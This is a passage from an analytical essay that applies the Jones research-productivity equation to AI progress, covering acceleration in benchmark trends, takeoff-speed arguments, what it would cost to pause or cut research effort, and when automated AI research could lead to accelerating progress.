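Suppose A and effort have both tripled every year, but effort then grows only 1.5-fold a year, perhaps because investors stop increasing their spending so fast. The table shows the total growth in A after effort slows.

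| Years after the change | Trend against time | Jones equation, λ = β = 1 | Jones equation, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 27-fold | 7.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 | 243-fold | 19-fold | 33-fold |

After five years, the trend against time overstates progress by a factor of 7 to 13. In both versions of the equation, r is 1 and A's growth eventually settles at 1.5-fold a year. But λ determines how soon that happens, so a forecaster who knows only r can predict the eventual pace but may be wrong about the years before it. If growth in effort sped up instead, the trend against time would understate progress.

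### Whether AI progress has been smooth

Anyone who extended a straight line from 2023 would have underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, the logarithm of METR's *time horizon*, and the ECI. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

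They fitted eight curves to each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. They started with the early data, scored each curve's forecasts for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. On every measure except WeirdML, curves that allow for acceleration forecast better than a single straight line. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, forecast best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

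WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused recent training on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check skills may not have improved as much.

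The size of the acceleration depends on the starting date. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The earlier rate is based partly on models from 2021 and 2022, whose scores Epoch AI describes as highly uncertain. The best score rose by only about 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so measuring from GPT-4 would show a much larger acceleration.

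In Epoch AI's most recent analysis, the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It rose from 136.6 for o1-mini that September to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. So the pace appears to have changed once and then held steady.

Time horizons show how much a forecast can depend on its starting date. In METR's January 2026 data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. The slower rate implies 48-fold growth over three years and the faster one about 5,000-fold. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is less than a month of progress at the faster rate. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the same measure sped up by only 40 per cent, and dates the change to October 2024.

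An acceleration like this does not by itself mean that returns to research have improved. Developers sharply raised spending on reinforcement learning from a very low base, so that input grew much faster than total compute. It can't keep outpacing total compute once it makes up a large share of the budget, and progress might then slow again. Reasoning may also have been an unusually good idea, which would appear in the Jones equation as a one-time rise in θ. The two main measures could also share a bias, since both depend largely on tasks that developers train for.

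### A fit that shows a plateau

In contrast, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that accelerates and then levels off, to the horizons of the 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

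They also propose a reason, using a second model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own sigmoid. This product can look exponential for years because a new technology takes over as the last one levels off. They date the inflection point to November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, exponential progress continues only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

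The idea is reasonable, but the fit is weak support for it. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon, not in its logarithm. A ten-minute error then counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a horizon of a few minutes, so the latest models largely determine the curve. The sigmoid's average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm. The comparison also uses the data that produced the fit, and the second model has more parameters than METR's. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their analysis an alternative, not a rebuttal.

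Later models have already contradicted the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR measured 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection, so the ceiling would be no more than about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same week as the paper, reached about 12 hours. Progress on the ECI did not slow either, as the best score rose 15 points in the year after June 2025.

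The version with two sigmoids is harder to test because its forecasts are close to METR's until about July 2026, and METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If reasoning levels off, the ECI may show it before the time horizon can.

### Whether past returns carry over to better researchers

A forecaster who trusts a trend assumes that whatever produced it will keep working the same way. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes a well-known case for expecting continuity. He argues that many people are trying to build useful AI, and that a system slightly worse than a revolutionary one would already be very valuable. Someone will therefore probably build the slightly worse system first, and its effects will be visible before the better one exists. By the same reasoning, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should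 come before one that is excellent at it.

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in history. He claimed that such growth would build up over several years instead of arriving without warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned the use of historical trends in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved while their brains stayed essentially the same. It doesn't show what would have happened if each better chip had also made the engineers think better or faster.

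Suppose chips double in speed in two years, and the engineers who design them are AIs running on those chips. If every doubling took the same amount of thinking, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Rising difficulty adds little to this total. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chips, and λ = 1, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before, and the series adds up to 4.7 years. In reality the engineers would also have to wait for factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the engineers think faster.

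We can add Yudkowsky's point to the Jones equation by including the ability of the average researcher, q:

$$g = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}q^{\omega}$$

As long as q stays constant, its effect is absorbed into θ, and forecasters cannot estimate ω from any amount of historical data. If q later rises in proportion to A while the number of researchers stays fixed, g becomes proportional to $A^{\omega-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates if ω is greater than β, even in a field where r is below 1. Past estimates of r describe the effect of adding more researchers of the same kind, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when the researchers get better.

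Even if researchers' minds stayed the same, their tools improved. Chip designers have used computers for decades, so the history of chips already includes some feedback from better chips to faster research. The objection also doesn't establish whether ω is large or small. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that it might be large, because a few-fold increase in brain size, along with other changes, accompanied an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so the gap between them and humans is weak evidence about a field where many people are deliberately pursuing the goal.

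The two arguments are compatible, since A can accelerate without a jump. Reasoning models are a small example. o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 6.6 points above the best model of three months earlier. At the previous pace of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 1.1 years, so it was a jump of about ten months by AI Impacts' method. A forecaster who looked only for large jumps would have dismissed it, but progress afterwards was more than twice as fast as before.

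That acceleration is not evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because it began in 2024, before AI systems were doing much research. The ECI has not clearly accelerated again since AI tools became common in research, though scarce compute may have kept the tools' effect too small to measure.

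## What it costs to speed up or slow down progress

The Jones equation can also be used to calculate what it would take to change the pace of research. The results below are calculated from the model, not measured. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that A was growing steadily before the change and that effort triples every year.

### Buying a faster pace

If a company multiplies its effort by x overnight, the growth rate of A rises by a factor of $x^{\lambda}$. Immediately doubling the pace therefore takes $2^{1/\lambda}$ times the effort, and halving it requires dividing effort by that same factor.

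| λ | Effort needed to double the pace | Effort left when the pace halves | Lead eventually gained from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% | 7.6 months |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 40% | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 25% | 15 months |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 3% | 3.2 years |

When λ is low, speeding up progress is expensive and moderate cuts barely slow it down. Published values of λ run from 0.14 to 1.4, so the cost of doubling the rate of progress is very uncertain. At 0.14, the value *GATE* applies to research spending, a company would need about 140 times its budget to double the rate.

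A one-time jump in effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a company quadruples its effort, then goes on tripling it every year. The pace of progress doubles at first, but rising difficulty brings it down to 41 per cent above normal after one year and 20 per cent after two. Eventually the company progresses no faster than before, though it stays 15 months ahead of where it would have been.

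To keep the pace doubled, the company must also grow its effort twice as fast, which here means ninefold a year instead of threefold. If λ is 0.5, it starts with four times its planned effort and reaches 12 times the plan after one year and 108 times after three. Over the first year, it uses eight times the total effort it had planned and gains one extra year of progress. If it then returns to its old plan, the lead shrinks to about eight months after one more year and five months after two.

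### Cutting effort for good

A permanent cut works in the opposite direction. Suppose effort falls by a factor of x and then resumes tripling every year from the lower level. The eventual delay follows in three steps:

1. In steady growth, A is proportional to $E^{r}$, so A eventually falls below its old path by a factor of $x^{r}$.
2. A grows at rate rn, where n is the growth rate of effort. It therefore needs a time of r ln(x)/(rn) to grow by that factor.
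3. The returns to research cancel out, which leaves

$$\text{eventual delay} = \frac{\ln x}{n}$$

Halving effort delays progress by 7.6 months, and a tenfold cut delays it by 2.1 years, whatever the values of λ and r. A company that has halved its effort needs 7.6 months of growth to get back to its old level, so its whole research programme runs 7.6 months late. With a higher r, the company loses more progress, but it would also have made that progress faster, so the delay is the same.

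λ determines how soon the delay builds up. At a time t after the cut, the accumulated form of the equation gives

$$D(t) = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\ln\left[e^{-\lambda n t} + x^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda n t}\right)\right]$$

| Time after the cut | Effort halved, λ = 1 | Effort halved, λ = 0.5 | Effort halved, λ = 0.2 | Tenfold cut, λ = 1 | Tenfold cut, λ = 0.5 | Tenfold cut, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
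| 1 year | 4.4 months | 2.9 | 1.4 | 10 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 years | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 18 | 13 | 7.7 |
| 5 years | 7.5 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 25 | 22 | 15 |
| Eventually | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

β does not appear in the formula. A forecaster who knows how fast effort grows can state the eventual delay without knowing λ or β, and needs only λ to say how much of it will have built up by a given date.

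### Stopping for a year

How long a one-year halt in AI research delays progress depends on whether the number of researchers and chips keeps growing during the halt. If that growth stops too, research resumes where it left off, with the same effort as before, and every later advance comes one year late.

If companies keep hiring and installing chips during the halt, they restart with three times the research effort while A is still at its old level. With λ at 0.5, research then runs at 1.7 times the normal pace and gradually catches up.

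| Time after restart | Remaining lag, λ = 1 | Remaining lag, λ = 0.5 | Remaining lag, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At restart | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| 2 years | 0.8 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

The large effort after the restart quickly makes up for the missed year if λ is high, but makes up for much less of it if λ is low, because extra effort used all at once then adds little.

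A halt whose effect fades can still work if the aim is to postpone a capability that is close. With λ at 0.5, a level of A that was due one month into the halt arrives 11.6 months late, while one due two years after the halt began arrives less than five months late.

### A cut with no later growth

These delays stay modest because effort soon starts tripling again. If computing power falls and stays low, the delay is much longer. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI progress might unfold, to consider a company that loses nine tenths of its computing power for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. It estimates that the company would take about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another as it would if its computing power had stayed constant, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

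A company that loses most of its chips keeps the models it has already trained, so dividing its accumulated training compute by ten would overstate the damage. Applying each new algorithm to all past training compute would understate the damage, because a better algorithm only helps with training the company still has the chips to do. The analysis therefore models capability as growing through new training, with each unit counting for more as software improves.

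Right after the cut, progress slows tenfold. It then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while the accumulated total grows slowly, so new training becomes larger relative to that total. Suppose the cut reduces the growth of A by a factor of k at any given level of A. The slowdown N then settles at

$$N = \left(k \cdot 10^{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

If β is close to zero, N is k. If β is very large, software stops helping and N is 10. With k = 4 and β = 1, N is 6.3, close to the published median.

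Unlike in the earlier delay formula, difficulty growth matters here, because the company has less hardware at every stage and must reach the same capability with better software. The analysis assumes that models are never trained from scratch, but some new capabilities may require it, so the real slowdown might be somewhat larger than estimated. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Another important input, how strongly research depends on experiment compute, again comes from a poll of AI researchers.

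### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Progress can slow down even if no one cuts research effort. If effort grows more slowly than before, the delay increases every year instead of levelling off. For example, if effort grew 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would fall a further 7.6 months behind its old schedule each year, and A would eventually fall behind at the same rate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, the product of A and training compute, and that A follows the Jones equation with experiment compute as its only input. In steady growth this gives

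$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(1 + r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from one per cent more effective compute. The 1 represents larger training runs and r represents better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The forecast needs only the past ratio of the two growth rates, so errors in γ and r separately do not affect it.

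As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the horizon rose roughly as a power of compute, as it should if the researchers' mathematical model is right. They estimated the exponent, γ, at 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The trend levels off slightly for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

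For the forecast, the researchers used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press. On those projections, the company's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The researchers extended the slower growth beyond 2030.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
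| One-month horizon, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due in 2033 would arrive five years late. When the researchers allowed the benefit of extra compute to decline as models grow, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

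Leaving out labour makes little difference. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when labour is left out. That calculation mistakenly gives labour the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill assigned to compute. Correcting the weights would bring the result even closer to 50 per cent.

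The forecast dates now look too late, because the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling the forecast assumes. Even if it doubled only every 196 days from the 12 hours that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours in early 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then cause little or no delay to that milestone at 50 per cent success. The faster growth also conflicts with the assumption that horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. The reasoning about delays still holds for more distant milestones, unless automated research replaces compute as the main source of progress, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption.

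### Why input growth is likely to slow

Threefold annual growth cannot last long in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. If spending on AI research and computing were $100 billion a year and tripled annually, it would exceed the entire output of the United States, about $30 trillion, in just over five years. If chips became cheaper, so that spending only had to double each year, it would take about eight years. Spending growth would have to slow well before then. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as running out of GDP, and name power and capital as other possible limits on compute.

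Larger investments also take longer to carry out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company has to wait for computing power at different levels of investment.

| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
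| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Suppose a company wants to see the results of each tenfold expansion of its compute before it commits to the next. Its compute can then grow at most 2.5-fold a year if the lead time is two and a half years, or 1.7-fold if it is four and a half. The company can grow faster by ordering the next expansion early, but it then risks far more money on results it has not yet seen.

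Local opposition adds to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. They also point out that investors rather than customers fund much of AI companies' spending. Even small obstacles to releasing models could therefore matter, because slower revenue growth makes the next round of investment harder to raise.

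Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's projections place the slowdown at least a year later. The limits are hard to dispute, but their timing depends on how much investors are willing to spend. A forecaster who expected a slowdown a few years too early would have missed several doublings of compute.

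### The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies slowed parts of their own work in 2026. OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it added new safeguards.

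Even if OpenAI had stopped all research for two weeks, the lag would have shrunk from 14 days to 8 within a year, assuming λ is 0.5 and inputs kept growing. The real loss was probably much smaller. If the paused training used a third of the company's research effort, progress slowed by 18 per cent and it lost two and a half days. It may have lost less if researchers used the idle chips for other experiments. A full two weeks of progress is about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, far too little to detect.

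Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic's competitive position, but it would slow the field much less because researchers can keep improving algorithms while a training run waits. If algorithmic efficiency (A) triples every year, a model that begins training six weeks late can use methods about 14 per cent more efficient. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, which took some effort away from capabilities.

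In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time to make AI systems safer. He did not propose to halt training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

In the model, permanently cutting effort to a third of its planned level eventually delays progress by one year, and cutting it to a ninth delays progress by two years. If the critical level is near, for example if it would otherwise be two years away, the same delay requires a deeper cut because it has less time to build up.

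| λ | Cut needed for a one-year delay | Cut needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.2 | 14-fold | 108-fold |

Cuts on this scale are far beyond anything the companies have announced. A full halt would be a simpler way to achieve the same delays, but only if it lasted long enough to offset the catch-up afterward.

### Which inputs have to slow

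The cuts in the table refer to everything that goes into research: the people who work on capabilities, the compute they use for experiments, and the compute that runs AI agents. Reducing only one of them has a smaller effect. Capability also depends on the size of training runs. If effective compute determines capability, the delay in capability is a weighted average of two delays:

$$D_{\text{capability}} = \frac{g_A D_A + g_T D_T}{g_A + g_T}$$

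Here $D_A$ is the delay in algorithms and $D_T$ the delay in training compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows 4.5-fold a year and A grows threefold, a one-year delay in algorithms alone postpones capability by about five months, and a one-year delay in training compute alone postpones it by about seven. Postponing capability by a full year takes a one-year delay in both.

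Whether a delay lasts depends mostly on chips. Companies order data centres years in advance, so new ones would continue to open during a halt in training, and researchers would return to more chips than they had before. The delay would then fade. A limit on chip production or purchases would cause a longer-lasting delay, but it would take a few years to have much effect because of the orders already placed.

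One company cannot delay the field much on its own. If a company that supplies a fifth of all relevant effort stopped for good, and the others neither replaced its contribution nor especially depended on it, the field would end up 2.4 months behind. This is why Amodei's plan relies on coordination between companies and then between governments. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal that goes further, in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown so that developing superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

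Slowing progress tenfold from the start would require cutting effort to a tenth if λ is 1, and to a hundredth if λ is 0.5. Effort could then grow by only about 12 per cent a year, whereas before it tripled each year. Governments would therefore have to limit the growth of computing power as well as how companies use it.

### Where the formulas fail

All these calculations treat effort as a single quantity that anyone can reduce and restore at will. In practice, some researchers would leave during a long halt and might not return. If effort resumed at 10 per cent below its planned path and stayed there, the company would never make up five weeks of the delay.

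Catching up also requires research to run faster than normal, at 1.7 times the usual pace in the example with λ at 0.5. But some steps have to happen in sequence, and more chips or people cannot shorten them. If each model takes three months to train and researchers need its results to design the next, a halt delays every later model. The lag then shrinks more slowly than the formula predicts, or not at all.

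Under Anthropic's new waiting period, the company will not use a model that advances the frontier in research to improve later models until 14 days after training it. Amodei recommends that legislation require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, reaching a critical level takes six more generations of models, an assumption he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six of 90 days to almost a year and a half.

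Even those totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of w days loses only w(1 − 1/s) days of progress at the new pace. With a model that speeds research up by 25 per cent, a 14-day wait loses 2.8 days and a 90-day wait loses 18. Over six generations, the losses add up to about 17 days or 108 days. The full wait would be lost only if research could not continue without the new model.

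The formulas are also unreliable if better algorithms help only in larger training runs. In that case, a limit on chips would delay progress by more than the weighted average implies, and a cut in research staff would delay it by less.

When AI does some of the research, the delay formula needs a different growth rate. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If better AI systems supply part of the growth in effort, a delay in A also reduces the effort that would have made up for it. If effort is proportional to outside inputs (people and chips) multiplied by some power of A, the formulas still work as long as growth is steady, but n must be the growth rate of the outside inputs alone.

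If research effort triples every year but outside inputs grow only 1.7-fold, with AI supplying the rest, halving the outside inputs delays progress by 15 months instead of 7.6. If research halts for a year while the numbers of people and chips keep growing, progress is still almost nine months behind one year after the restart, instead of six. If outside inputs do not grow at all and AI systems do all the research, a one-year halt delays all later progress by a full year.

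## Forecasts for when AI systems supply the research effort

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows only because A grows. Setting E = kA in the Jones equation, where k is a constant, gives

$$g = \theta k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace of progress by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues make effort proportional to A for two reasons. If better software lets AI systems run on less compute, doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers on the same chips. If it makes training more efficient instead, the company gets more capable researchers rather than more of them. They assume that doubling training efficiency still has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, but admit that this assumption is questionable.

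The AI research workforce would be enormous from the start. By one estimate, OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do one human researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that would be equivalent to 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

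To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

1. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A makes progress $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, times as fast.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. Progress is ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, when A has grown about 370-fold.
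4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as at the recent pace, this happens after about 17 months.

A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. In general, if $T_1$ is the length of the first doubling, the pace becomes tenfold after

$$t_{10} = \frac{0.9\,T_1}{1-2^{\beta-\lambda}}$$

The same formula without the 0.9 gives the time when A becomes infinite, which is 19 months here. Nobody expects that to happen, so the equation must stop being accurate soon after the point that interests forecasters.

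The result depends on λ as much as on r. Chan and colleagues' λ is probably too high, because it largely reflects the assumptions of Ho and Whitfill's estimation method. The table also shows the results for λ = 0.6, which Davidson and Houlden assume for crowding alone, and λ = 0.3, which they use once they account for scarce experiment compute.

| r | λ = 1.40 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
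| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | tenfold pace after 17 months | 37 months | 6 years |
| 1.2 | tenfold pace after 27 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 | no change | no change | no change |
| 0.8 | half the pace after 16 months | 41 months | 7 years |

With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.3, progress accelerates without outside help, but so slowly that new data centres would probably matter more. Progress continues even when r is below 1. In the last row, with λ at 1.40, A still grows about 80-fold in five years, compared with 10,000-fold at a constant pace.

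All these figures start from today's pace. They leave out any jump when millions of automated researchers first begin work.

### Which inputs r covers

Chan and colleagues define r as the return to extra research labour with compute fixed, but they acknowledge that their estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute lowers λ from 1.40 to 0.47 and r from 1.39 to 0.46. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress halves in about ten months instead of rising tenfold in 17. This assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute needed for useful experiments.

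Other forecasts use the same letter, or nearly the same phrase, for different quantities.

| Source | What counts as progress | What counts as effort | Central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Training efficiency | Labour, estimated from numbers of authors | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency | People, experiment compute and AI labour together | 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Anything as useful as running more AI copies | Labour, after a deduction for fixed compute | 1.2 |

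The two values of 1.2 in the table are not equivalent, because Davidson and Houlden adjust theirs for fixed compute and new capabilities, while Chan and colleagues do not.

### When AI does only part of the research

Full automation may be years away, and a feedback loop can accelerate progress before then. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for this as a product of three elasticities:

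$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in AI capability from one per cent more algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage rise in total research effort from one per cent more capability. Their product is the percentage rise in research effort from one per cent more algorithmic efficiency. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues set that product to 1, which reduces the condition to r > 1.

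Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each additional point multiplies capability by 2.72. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives an $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ of about 6.5, assuming better algorithms and more training compute have the same effect. Doubling A then adds about 4.5 ECI points.

With r at 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is an increase of 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

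The actual gain is an estimated 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is (ln 4) / 16, or 0.087 per point. The staff were rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so this figure is approximate. In a separate note, METR researchers who worked on the calibration call it "very loose" and a first draft.

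With the fourfold gain since February 2025, the loop is 56 per cent as strong as it needs to be, and r would have to be 1.8 instead of 1 to reach the threshold. If the gain was twofold, r would have to be about 3.6. If it was 1.4-fold, the low end of METR's survey of technical workers, r would have to be 7.3.

A higher r would help less than these figures suggest, because r and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ both depend on how fast A grows. If A has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, while effort tripled, r is 2.1. But the ECI has still risen by about 14 points a year, so each doubling of A was worth fewer points. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 5.4 with threefold growth in A and 3.7 with tenfold growth. The gain needed per point falls from 19 per cent to 13 per cent, so 9 per cent is too low in both cases.

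### What companies spend on AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ from budgets rather than from self-reported productivity. They treat one more ECI point as equivalent to running some percentage more copies of the AI, which earlier research on the trade-off between training and inference compute puts at 15 to 30 per cent. They then multiply that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

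No company publishes that share, but we can work out how large it would have to be. With r at 1, it must exceed half of all research spending if a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more copies. If a point is equivalent to only 15 per cent more, even the whole budget would barely be enough. If AI systems did all the labour, and labour had a weight of one third with experiments making up the rest, one point would add 5 to 10 per cent to research effort, and r would have to be between 1.5 and 3.1.

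The same figures partly support Chan and colleagues' assumption that training efficiency counts as much as extra researchers. A one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 6.5 per cent, which is equivalent to adding between 1 and 2 per cent more copies. The underlying estimates come from two studies that used different tasks and older models, so the range could easily be wrong.

The loop requires only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration limited to programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. A forecaster who expected the economy to speed up at the same time might miss the narrower acceleration.

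### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Treating capability as a single number also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. AI systems can perform a share α of the tasks, and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ and the number of people is L, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only to

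$$\bar{R} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If σ is 0.61, as in the calibration, and AI can perform half of the tasks, this ceiling is 5.9 times what people could do alone. It rises to about 370 times if AI can perform 90 per cent of the tasks, and 134,000 times at 99 per cent. Benjamin Jones's work on bottlenecks would lead us to expect such a ceiling. As AI labour becomes plentiful relative to people, each additional unit adds less to research.

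Automating more tasks raises the ceiling on research effort, but reaching that ceiling also takes enough AI labour. If AI systems take on new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. For acceleration to sustain itself, both the ceiling and the supply of AI labour must double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. This can happen even if AI never becomes able to do every task, as long as the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

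| Return to research | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of AI labour from a fixed stock of chips | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ceiling set by tasks that AI cannot do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli takes the first estimate from published rates of software progress. The second combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of how long people take to do research tasks. Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. The supply of AI labour is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them, which suggests that forecasters worry too much about the last few human tasks.

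The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations accelerate in the fifth where efficiency improves most slowly, compared with 85 per cent in the fifth where it improves fastest. The 49 per cent figure is probably too high for AI research as a whole, because the model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips they need for experiments.

### How far an explosion could go

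Knowing whether progress would accelerate does little to help forecasters estimate how much progress would follow. Davidson and Houlden simulate the progress that would follow an assumed 900-fold increase in research labour, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
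| Exponent on parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
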